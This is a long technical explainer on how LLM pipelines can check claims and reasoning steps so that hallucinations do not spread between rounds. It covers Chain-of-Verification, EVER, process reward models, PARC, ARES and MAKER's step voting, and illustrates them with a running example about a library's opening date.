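Cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average in the three designs where agents checked each other's work or a coordinator checked it, and by 31.4% on financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors. But fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall, and the type of task mattered far more. A coordinated team scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news in parallel, and 50% lower on a planning game where each step depended on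 the previous one.

Research on the library would be easy to split between two agents, one searching newspapers and the other the council's minutes. If only the newspaper agent assumed 1921, the coordinator would see two different dates and could investigate the discrepancy. But if the council's original request gave the date as 1921, both agents would use that date in their searches, and the coordinator might see no disagreement.

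## Checking claims before they are passed on

If the council's own request contains the wrong opening date, the pipeline has to compare the date with evidence, preferably before another round builds on it, because adding more agents will not expose the error. A gate can make this comparison between two rounds or after each sentence of a single answer.

### The general method

Most claim checkers follow some version of these steps:

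1. Split the draft into atomic claims and reword each so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1921" becomes "The Marlow Street library opened in 1921".
2. Choose which claims to check. This may be all of them, or only those about which the writing model was least certain.
3. Gather evidence for each claim without relying on the draft.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
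5. Keep, correct, flag or delete the claim, then pass the text to the next round.

The method grew out of tools for scoring finished answers, such as FActScore, which can use Wikipedia as evidence, and SAFE, which uses web searches. Both stop at the fourth step, so they measure hallucinations without preventing them from spreading. They are also slow. According to Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

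### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model check its own draft without any outside source (*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2023). In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model then writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and removes her from the final list.

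The versions of the method differ in what the model reads while answering. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers in a single call, with the draft in its context. In the factored version, each question goes into a separate call that does not contain the draft, so the model can't copy mistakes from it. A third version adds a call that compares each answer with the draft. The table shows results for biographies by Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta. The last two columns are estimates from the first two.

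| Version | Facts per biography | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. The method worked less well on lists of people by profession and birthplace. The best version for that task cut false names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about 12 of the 33 correct names across the 56 test questions.

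These figures are totals for the final text. The difference between the joint and factored versions comes closest to measuring propagation, since copying from the draft is one way for an error to spread. Hiding the draft raised the supported share by 2.9 percentage points, much less than the 7.7 points gained from the explicit comparison.

The form of the question also matters. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names in the final answers were correct when the model's checking questions were open, compared with 19% when they were yes-or-no. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained. A gate should therefore use an open question such as "When did the Marlow Street library open?" and compare the answer with 1921.

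### Checking uncertain claims during writing

Chain-of-Verification starts after the draft is complete, when later sentences may already depend on a false one. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, stopped the model after every sentence. The model picked out the important concepts, such as names and dates, and the software scored each concept by the lowest probability among its tokens. Averaging the probabilities would hide uncertainty about a name like "Joe Biden", because "Biden" is easy to predict once the model has written "Joe". For each uncertain concept, the model wrote a yes-or-no question and answered it from web search results. If the check failed, the model repaired the sentence before writing the next one.

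Varshney and colleagues tested this on articles about 150 topics and labelled the first five sentences of each by hand. The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5% for GPT-3.5. They also found that a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier one was. Snowballing could explain this, but so could the obscurity of some topics.

Separate tests of detection and repair allow a rough estimate of how much it helped to stop and correct errors early. Checking with web search caught 86% of the false sentences, and the repair fixed 57.6% of those. At these rates, checking and repairing finished articles would have reduced the error rate from 47.5% to about 25%, allowing for a few true sentences that the repair spoiled. The actual error rate was about ten points lower, which may be because later sentences started from corrected text. But the method can also leave the search results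 in the context, which would improve the next sentence even if the previous one had been true.

A pipeline that checks only the claims a model is uncertain about may miss claims that build on an earlier fabrication. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty returns almost to normal soon after it fabricates something. It would be sensible to also check any claim that many others depend on, however confident the model seems.

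### Checking every sentence

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checks every sentence regardless of confidence, labelling each concept as true, false or lacking enough information. It uses the evidence to correct a contradicted concept, but rewrites the whole sentence if there is no evidence either way. It then checks the new sentence. If support is still missing, it marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text, or declines to answer a short question.

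The table shows the share of supported facts in biographies of 183 people.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No search or check | 36.8% | 71.8% |
| EVER, with the model answering from memory | 46.7% | 75.2% |
| EVER, with a search for each check | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Search before writing, without EVER | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Search before writing, with EVER | 86.4% | 95.8% |

Most of the gain came from access to evidence. Searching before writing did about as well as checking each sentence afterwards, but doing both worked best. The scores cover only the facts left in the text, so they don't measure how many true facts the method removed.

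Kang and colleagues argue that their method, EVER, works better because it stops errors from snowballing, but their comparisons don't isolate this effect. With Llama 65B and no search, EVER scored 72.9% and Chain-of-Verification scored 71.4%, a small gap between scores that came from different automatic judges. On questions that need several facts, EVER gave 42.3% exact answers, compared with 40.3% for a method that corrects the whole chain of reasoning at once, but the two methods drew their evidence from different sources.

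*Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) more directly compared checking each sentence with checking a whole answer. A small model trained for the purpose judged the text, and GPT-4o rewrote what the small model rejected. Answer quality was almost the same with both approaches, but rewriting single sentences took 24% to 46% fewer tokens.

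This tested the cost of checking more than how errors spread. The answers were complete before the software split them into sentences, so correcting the second sentence could not change what the original model had written in the third. Ko and colleagues also report that in 26.3% of wrong answers on one dataset and 48.9% on another, every sentence from the first error onwards was false. Those figures would include answers whose only false sentence was the last one.

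An experiment to measure the benefit of early checking would use the same checker, evidence and repairs in two conditions. In one, the model would continue from each repaired sentence, and in the other, it would finish the answer before any repairs began. The difference in new false claims would show how much propagation the early repairs prevented.

### Newer ways to check while the model writes

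Searching after every sentence is too slow for many uses. Obeso and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal activations and estimate, at each token, the probability that it belongs to an invented name, date or citation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest value within it. The classifier runs as part of the model's normal computation, so it adds almost no delay. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, it had an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 with some additional training of the model. A version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71.

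Claude used web search to label the classifier's training data. In a test of that labelling, Claude caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged names and dates, so some of the training labels were wrong. The classifier also can't supply the right date. A pipeline could use it to choose which claims to check by search, or to make the model stop and output "I don't know".

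*HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues) also relies on internal signals, and can intervene before the model writes a false claim. When the model has source documents, *LettucePrevent* blocks numbers that the documents don't support before the model can select them. In three open models, this cut unsupported numbers written in digits by 65% to 86% and added 5% to 9% to the running time. But some models then wrote the numbers in words. With those included, the reduction was 52% to 65%, according to an automatic detector.

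Some evidence from inside models suggests that early correction is easier. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes an experiment that copied activations from a correct run into one that was going wrong. This corrected 29.2% of the false runs at the first step of generation but only 12.5% by the third. Corrupting a correct run worked equally well at any step. The published percentages would fit a sample of just 24 runs, so the exact decline is uncertain.

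A checker that looks only at the newest sentence can miss errors inherited from earlier ones. "The library has served the town for more than a century" follows correctly from an opening in 1921, but it may be false if that date is wrong. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by separately scoring the latest step and all the reasoning so far.

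### What a filter costs

Every checker makes two kinds of mistake: it lets some false claims through and rejects some true ones. Suppose a text has N claims, of which a share e is false. If the filter catches a share d of the false claims and wrongly removes a share f of the true ones, then

true claims left = N(1 − e)(1 − f)

false claims left = Ne(1 − d)

If 10 of 100 claims are false, a filter that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly removes 10% of true ones leaves 81 true claims and 2 false ones. The false share falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the filter removes 9 true claims to get rid of 8 false ones.

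When errors are rare, the same filter removes many more true claims for each false one. If only one claim in 100 is false, it removes on average 9.9 true claims and 0.8 false ones, a ratio of about 12 to 1. That may be worthwhile for the opening date, since much of the leaflet depends on it, but it rarely would be for a passing remark about the architect. As models become more accurate, a filter needs a lower rate of false alarms to remain useful.

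Running the filter in every round increases the number of true claims lost. The table assumes that no round adds new claims and that each check wrongly removes 10% of the remaining true claims.

| Times filtered | True claims left | False claims left if every check catches 80% | False claims left if the survivors always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 73 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 0.08 | 2 |
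| 5 | 53 | 0.003 | 2 |

The last column is more realistic for a filter that uses the same model and evidence every round, because later checks then catch little that the first one missed, as in Singh and Pawar's chain. In this case, 3.6% of the claims left after five rounds are false, up from 2.4% after one round, because the filter keeps removing true claims while the same two false ones pass every time.

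If the filter also makes the same mistakes about true claims each round, further rounds change nothing. Either way, a pipeline would do better to record which claims have passed and on what evidence, and check only new or altered ones. A second check of an old claim should use a different source.

### Deleting, correcting or flagging

The filter in this example rejects 17 claims, of which 8 are false. Deleting the rejected claims is one of three options. If the repair rates that Varshney and colleagues measured for sentences also applied to these claims, the options would compare as follows.

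| Treatment of the 17 rejected claims | True claims passed on | False claims passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 81 | 2 |
| Correct | 94 | 6 |
| Flag | 90 | 10, of which 8 carry a flag |

Deletion leaves the fewest false claims, but it leaves gaps. If a later step requires an opening date, the model may invent another one. Replacing the deleted claim with "opening date not established" would make that less likely.

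Correction loses the fewest true claims, because a model that rechecks a true sentence against evidence usually leaves it true. In tests by Varshney and colleagues, only 3% of wrongly rejected sentences became false. However, more than 40% of the false sentences remained false after correction, when they can misleadingly look trustworthy. Correction can also produce a true sentence about the wrong subject. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, the model falsely called him the 35th US president, and the correction changed the name to John F. Kennedy.

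Flagging a claim discards no information, so it is the best choice when the evidence is unclear. It works only if later rounds keep the flag and act on it. A summary can easily drop the words "not sure", so the software should store the flag in a separate field beside the claim.

These treatments also suit different errors. A gate that has the council's minutes can correct the date, but a gate that finds no evidence for the date should flag it. Deletion makes most sense for a claim that is unsupported and unnecessary, such as the one about the returning soldiers. After correcting or deleting a claim, the pipeline still has to find the statements that depended on it.

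### When the checker has the same beliefs

Self-checking works best when a model has learned the right answer but wrote something else. Zhang and colleagues saw this when ChatGPT, in a new session, rejected most of the flights it had invented. If the model wrongly associates the library with 1921, hiding the draft from it won't help, and neither will using a second model that learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

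Outside evidence makes a large difference to checking. When GPT-3.5 answered the checking questions from memory, it caught 64% of false sentences and wrongly flagged 39% of true ones. With web search, it caught 86% but wrongly flagged 48%. In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues also report that models tend to accept their own wrong answers when checking them, and suggest having the model compare several possible answers.

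Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, tried to improve self-checking by having the model plan how to check a text, carry out the plan, give a verdict and then revise the text if necessary. With GPT-3.5, this removed 72.5% of the hallucinations in answers to questions, compared with 20.5% for simply asking the model whether the answer was hallucinated. But only 25.5% of the hallucinated answers became acceptable, meaning that they closely matched a reference answer, because the model could often detect an error without knowing the correct answer. For summaries, where the source document was in the context, the procedure removed 59.5% of the hallucinations and made 59.0% of the hallucinated summaries acceptable.

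The improvement also brought many more false alarms. Zhao and Zhang don't state the rate, but if half of the test answers were sound, their accuracy and F1 scores imply that the careful procedure wrongly flagged nearly 40% of sound answers, compared with about 2% for the simple question. In a text with few errors, it would flag far more true claims than false ones. All the tests used single texts, so they provide no evidence about how hallucinations spread.

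Plausible numbers are especially hard to check without a source. A library could as easily have opened in 1921 as in 1951, and reasoning about the text won't show which date is right.

### When there is no evidence, or no single answer

The evidence needed to check a claim may not exist or may not be online. Kang and colleagues read 300 claims that their checker had labelled as lacking enough information. For 65% of them, the evidence didn't mention the point. Another 15% needed an inference from the evidence, 9% were subjective, and the checker had mislabelled the remaining 11%. Treating every claim with this label as false would delete many true statements, but letting them all pass would admit most made-up ones.

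*MedBench v5* reports that missing evidence also makes false claims more likely to spread through a conversation. When a check finds no evidence, the next round should therefore receive that result along with the claim.

Open-ended answers also contain judgments that no search can settle. One checking question in the biography test asked whether the footballer Bobo Baldé had "left a lasting impact on the football world". The retrieved evidence gave his date of birth and position. A model might also tell the council that renovating the library would preserve the character of the street. A checker should label that recommendation as a judgment and check the facts given to support it, such as the building's age and the cost of repairs.

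### When checking adds errors

A checker that rewrites text can make a good answer worse. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, answers that GPT-4o wrote from memory scored 34.8 out of 100 for factual content. The score fell to 29.4 after the small model checked the answers and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected sentences. The same process raised the scores of two weaker models to 29.4 and 29.6. The final quality therefore depended mostly on the rewriting step.

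One way to decide when to stop checking is to repeat the check until the text stops changing. *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models* (Chang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) does this for descriptions of images. If the meaning is still changing after a fixed number of rounds, the software returns the first revision, on the assumption that errors have begun to accumulate. This limits the damage, but a stable answer can still be false. If a draft wrongly gives 1921 as the year the library opened, and the checker has the same error, it will leave the date unchanged in the first round and stop.

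## Checking reasoning steps against their premises, and voting on each step

A checker that compares each claim with evidence can approve a conclusion that the model reached by faulty reasoning. The pipeline therefore also needs to check whether each reasoning step follows from its premises, the earlier statements it relies on.

### True steps and valid steps

Suppose that in 2026 the council asks a model whether the library is old enough for a repair grant and when it will turn 100. According to the minutes, the reading room opened in 1921 and the library 30 years later. The grant requires a building at least 70 years old. The model makes an arithmetic mistake in step 2.

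| Step | True? | Follows from the statements it uses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reading room opened in 1921. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The library opened 30 years later, in 1941. | No, in 1951 | No |
| 3. The library is therefore 85 years old. | No, 75 | Yes, from step 2 |
| 4. It is old enough for the grant. | Yes | Yes, from step 3 |
| 5. It will turn 100 in 2051. | Yes | No, step 3 implies 2041 |

A fact-checker and a validity check would both flag step 2, but only the fact-checker would flag step 3, and only the validity check would flag step 5. Step 4 passes both checks, but only by luck, because the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer if the grant had required 80 years.

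Researchers disagree about how to label the steps after a first error. *ProcessBench* (2024), a widely used test of error detection in mathematics, requires finding only the first error, because the correctness of later steps is debatable. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels all the later steps incorrect, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards them. These rules are convenient for building a test, but a pipeline also has to check the later steps, because the next round builds on them. If software discarded everything after step 2, the council would not learn that it can apply for the grant.

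### Process reward models

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as

p_t = PRM([question, steps 1 to t − 1], step t)

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) was an early comparison of feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. Feedback on final answers alone was enough to get the answers right and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be right.

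Developers can use a process reward model (PRM) to pick the best of several solutions or to find the step from which a model should redo its solution. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), for example, the model rewrites its solution from the lowest-scoring step onwards.

Training a PRM requires labelled steps. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), human experts labelled the steps in an early collection, PRM800K, and the work was slow and expensive. The common alternative, Monte Carlo labelling, has a model continue from each step several times and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer. This can give a false step a good label. In the library example, nearly every continuation from "1941" would still conclude that the building qualifies for the grant. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with a related problem,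 in which a wrong step looks right because the model corrects it later.

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a process reward model (PRM) that approved everything would score zero. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the original results, PRMs did poorly on harder problems and often did worse than general models prompted to criticize each step.

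The quality and amount of step-level training data still matter for process reward models (PRMs). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels, and it averaged 27.7 out of 100, lower than a PRM trained on the paper's own kind of label. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall score and much more step-level training data than its competitors.

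PRMs also react to changes that don't affect correctness. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public models on 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning. Two models were most sensitive to the position of steps, and two others, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, were most sensitive to padding with extra steps. If a pipeline round rewrites an earlier model's reasoning, the PRM's score could therefore change even though the reasoning is no better or worse.

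Step scorers are particularly weak at handling errors inherited from earlier steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows one that gives high rewards to steps after a fatal error. A test that counts only the first error would not penalize this. PRMBench is more informative here because, according to *GPRM* (2026), it requires a model to find all the faulty steps.

### Training on planted errors

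*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) trained a separate process reward model (PRM) for each of six kinds of hallucination. A step can contradict the user's information, the user's instructions or an earlier step, or it can contain a miscalculation, a factual error or an invented claim that nobody can verify.

Llama-3-70B generated the training data. It selected steps in correct solutions that could plausibly contain a given kind of error, then wrote a faulty version of each, following instructions and two worked examples. This produced 12,000 examples for each of two sets of mathematics problems.

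The six PRMs together then picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the chosen answer was right 57% or 58% of the time, depending on the base model. A majority vote got 48%, and a single PRM trained on the same errors without their types got 54%. Including the error types added three or four percentage points, which is three or four problems if the test used the 100 problems that the researchers sampled from MATH.

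One of their examples suggests that the method still struggles with validity. A box has edges of prime length and a volume of 385, so the edges are 5, 7 and 11 and the surface area is 334. In step 6 the model writes 74 instead of 70 and gets a total of 338. Step 7 rearranges the sum wrongly, and step 8 gives the correct answer, 334. Li and colleagues present this as a success because FG-PRM scored step 7 at only 0.07. But it scored step 6, where the first error occurs, at 0.87, and step 8, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps, at 0.88.

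*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead plants errors in the structure of an argument, such as a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning. It starts from chains of formal rules and has a model translate them into English.

### Comparing several lines of reasoning

A thinking model can reach the same answer through incompatible lines of reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question is where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of the four answers were New York, but one line of reasoning was about Procter & Gamble and "Smith & Nance", another about Ogilvy and a third about Smith Barney. A detector that compared only the answers would count those three as consistent.

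Their method, RACE, starts from an identity for the combined uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A to a question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

H is entropy, and I measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. The software takes the model's main output and five more samples, and a small model condenses each line of reasoning to its essential steps. RACE then adds up four scores with equal weight:

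- how far the sampled reasoning contradicts the steps of the main reasoning
- how much the sampled answers vary
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- what share of the names in the original reasoning are missing from the condensed version, which may be a sign of speculation

Wang and colleagues tested seven thinking models on four sets of factual questions. RACE had the highest AUROC in 27 of the 28 combinations, all but QwQ-32B on SQuAD. Its average AUROC was about 0.036 higher than that of SINdex, the refined form of semantic entropy that RACE uses for its second score. Without the condensing step, comparing the original reasoning paragraph by paragraph scored only 0.49 to 0.71. Checking an answer added 49% to the time needed to produce it, mostly because of the extra samples.

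RACE gives one score to the whole answer and doesn't locate the faulty step. It would also miss an error that all the samples share, such as a wrong opening date in the council's request.

### Linking each step to the steps it uses

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, track inherited errors directly. Their method, PARC, turns a list of steps into a network in which each step has links to its premises. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The algorithm has three stages:

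1. For each step, a model reads the question and all the earlier steps and lists the premises.
2. A model checks the step's mathematics in isolation, then checks its logic against the premises alone. A step that fails either check has a native error.
3. Software follows the links. A step that passed both checks but has an incorrect premise has an accumulation error.

In the library example, steps 2 and 5 have native errors, and steps 3 and 4 have accumulation errors. Step 4 counts as an error even though its statement is true, because PARC judges how the model reached a statement.

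Finding the premises was fairly easy. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96% of them on all four sets of problems. The table shows how often models labelled steps correctly in wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

| What the model read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it had found | 89% | 75% | 58% |
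| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises it had found | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The last column shows a large improvement, but the 12% and 13% measure how often errors were labelled correctly, not how often they were detected. If a model noticed an inherited error but called it native, the label counted as wrong. PARC has an advantage on this score because software assigns the accumulation label by following links, whereas the ordinary method has the model choose among the labels.

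PARC also raises more false alarms. On fully correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o rejected 8% of the steps when it was given only the premises, compared with 1% when it was given everything. One false alarm can lead to more, because the software also rejects every step that depends on the rejected one.

The labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its error labels in five of them. Errors that GPT-4o had planted in correct solutions were easier to label than natural ones. When given the premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of the steps correctly in school problems with planted errors and 65% in naturally wrong solutions.

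### Judging a step only on sound premises

PARC treats each earlier step as either correct or incorrect, but a checker is often unsure. ARES, the method in You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, carries that uncertainty forward. It relies on an entailment model, which reads some premises and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows. The user supplies the starting facts and a probability that each is sound. The software then runs through the chain N times:

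1. Include each starting fact with its given probability.
2. Take the next step and have the entailment model score it from 0 to 1, using only the statements currently included.
3. Record the score, and include the step as a premise with a probability equal to that score.
4. Repeat for the remaining steps.

The final score of step k is the average over all the runs:

τ̂_k = (1/N) × (sum of the scores recorded for step k)

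A step counts as an error if its score is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the entailment model gives the false opening year in step 2 a score of 0.1. The software then keeps that year in about a tenth of the runs. Step 3, the age of 85, scores 1 when the year is present and 0 when it is absent, so it also averages about 0.1. A checker that read all the earlier steps would probably have given step 3 a score close to 1.

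ARES and PARC can give different verdicts on a true statement. The minutes alone imply that the library qualifies for the grant and will turn 100 in 2051, so a capable entailment model would accept steps 4 and 5 without steps 2 and 3. This is an advantage in a pipeline designed to keep whatever it safely can.

The guarantee concerns the number of runs. For a chain of m steps, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

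then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of its true average. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray, and adds up the chances of failure over the m steps. With ten steps and both δ and ε at 0.1, N is 265.

But the "true average" is the average score the entailment model would give over infinitely many runs. The theorem limits only the sampling error, not the entailment model's own mistakes. If that model assigns a high probability to 1921 plus 30 being 1941, ARES will estimate that probability precisely but won't correct the error. The method also assumes the starting facts are true, so it would count a false date in the council's request as sound.

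The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Test | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | Starting facts only | One judge for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
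| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |

The ClaimTrees dataset was built to include inherited errors. A chain derives one symbol from another by stated rules, but one step uses a rule that was never stated, so everything after that point is unsound. ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

On the two tests that were not built this way, ARES was about level with the best alternative. The ARES paper explains that errors spread less in those chains and that the annotations don't always record when they do. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, ARES scored below a single judge on PRMBench and did no better than guessing on DeltaBench. There is therefore good evidence that ARES handles inherited errors when each step is easy to judge, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary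 reasoning.

ARES can also use a PRM as its entailment model. On ten-step ClaimTrees, this raised the score from 0.594 for the PRM alone to 0.733. Most of the gain came from changing how the premises were presented, since the PRM already scored 0.715 when given all the earlier steps as premises.

### Voting on each step

PARC and ARES check a finished chain for errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that tries to stop each error before the next step. MAKER has three parts.

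First, it splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each to a separate call, with only the information that step needs. This prevents self-conditioning, because no call's input includes a history of earlier mistakes. Second, it discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model's reasoning has also gone wrong in such responses. Third, it keeps sampling answers to the same step until one has k more votes than any other.

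The chance that the vote picks the right answer is easy to work out when only two answers compete. Let each vote be right with probability p, independently of the others. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since one answer must eventually win,

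P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote does, so

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With k = 1, this is the familiar pˢ. The table shows what happens at 99% accuracy per vote.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost zero | 1.0 |
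| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Almost zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 takes about a third more computation and changes the outcome from probable failure to near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works only if the steps are small, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per step, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single steps.

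MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the resulting position. With k = 3, meaning that an answer had to lead every other answer by three votes to be accepted, the system made every move correctly.

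The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the same puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of instructions without a mistake. They therefore put the strategy in the prompt and left the model only to execute it. The result shows that a million-step task can succeed even when about one response in a thousand is wrong, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could plan such a task.

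### Shared errors and open-ended questions

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Suppose the library opened in 1951, but a model writes 1951 only 40% of the time and 1921 the rest. The right date then wins only 23% of the time with k = 3, and less than 2% with k = 10. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Even if every other step in a million-step task were reliable, the task would still fail more than three times in four.

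Even the Hanoi steps were not equally reliable. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, which would be practically impossible if every vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The first two votes were also both wrong on more steps than expected. Discarding suspicious responses reduced these shared errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider its main benefit. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

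A trial run can easily miss such steps. Before the full task, the researchers ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with as many as 3 bad steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the full task. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make errors less alike. This would help if an odd phrase had confused the model, but not if the model had learned the wrong date.

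*LEAD* (2026) notes that discarding the history in this single-step approach stops errors from building up through the context. But a false answer that wins its vote still passes to the next calls, which have no history to compare it with.

Open-ended questions violate the assumptions in other ways. As in a debate, free-text answers rarely match exactly, so no answer would gain a lead in the vote. There may be several good answers, or none that anyone can identify in advance, in which case nobody can measure p or choose k. It is also hard to decide what each call needs to read. A call in the puzzle needs only the position of the disks, but a paragraph about the library's early years may depend on anything found so far.

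Meyerson and colleagues propose having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. This could match a date written in two formats, though the judge would add errors of its own. They have also begun to let agents vote on how to divide a task. They call the first results promising, but the trial task was multiplying large numbers, which has one right answer.

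## Removing, rebuilding or repairing the history

MAKER gives each call only what its step needs, but most chatbot software sends the whole conversation with every call, so the false opening date stays in the model's input until the conversation ends.

### How much history real conversations need

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tried sending less. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages. Each model answered with the full history and with four shorter versions:

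- the user's messages only, with a placeholder where each answer had been (assistant omission)
- the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer
- the last exchange only
- nothing except the current message

GPT-5 compared each of these answers with the full-history answer, once for quality and once for staying on topic. Summaries and the last exchange each matched the full history on quality for three of the four models and on topic for all four, using about an eighth of the text. Omission matched it on quality for one model and on topic for two, while deleting everything did not match it on either measure for any model.

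"Matched" is a loose term here, because Huang and colleagues counted a short history as comparable if the confidence intervals for the two win rates overlapped or lay within ten percentage points of each other.

Short histories do well partly because many messages don't refer to anything earlier. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that make sense alone, such as asking for an imaginary Wes Anderson film after an imaginary Christopher Nolan one. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an answer, and 33.1% referred back without giving concrete feedback. If the council writes "make the second paragraph shorter", the model can't do it without seeing that paragraph. On follow-ups, omission won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2, a loss that the overall averages hide.

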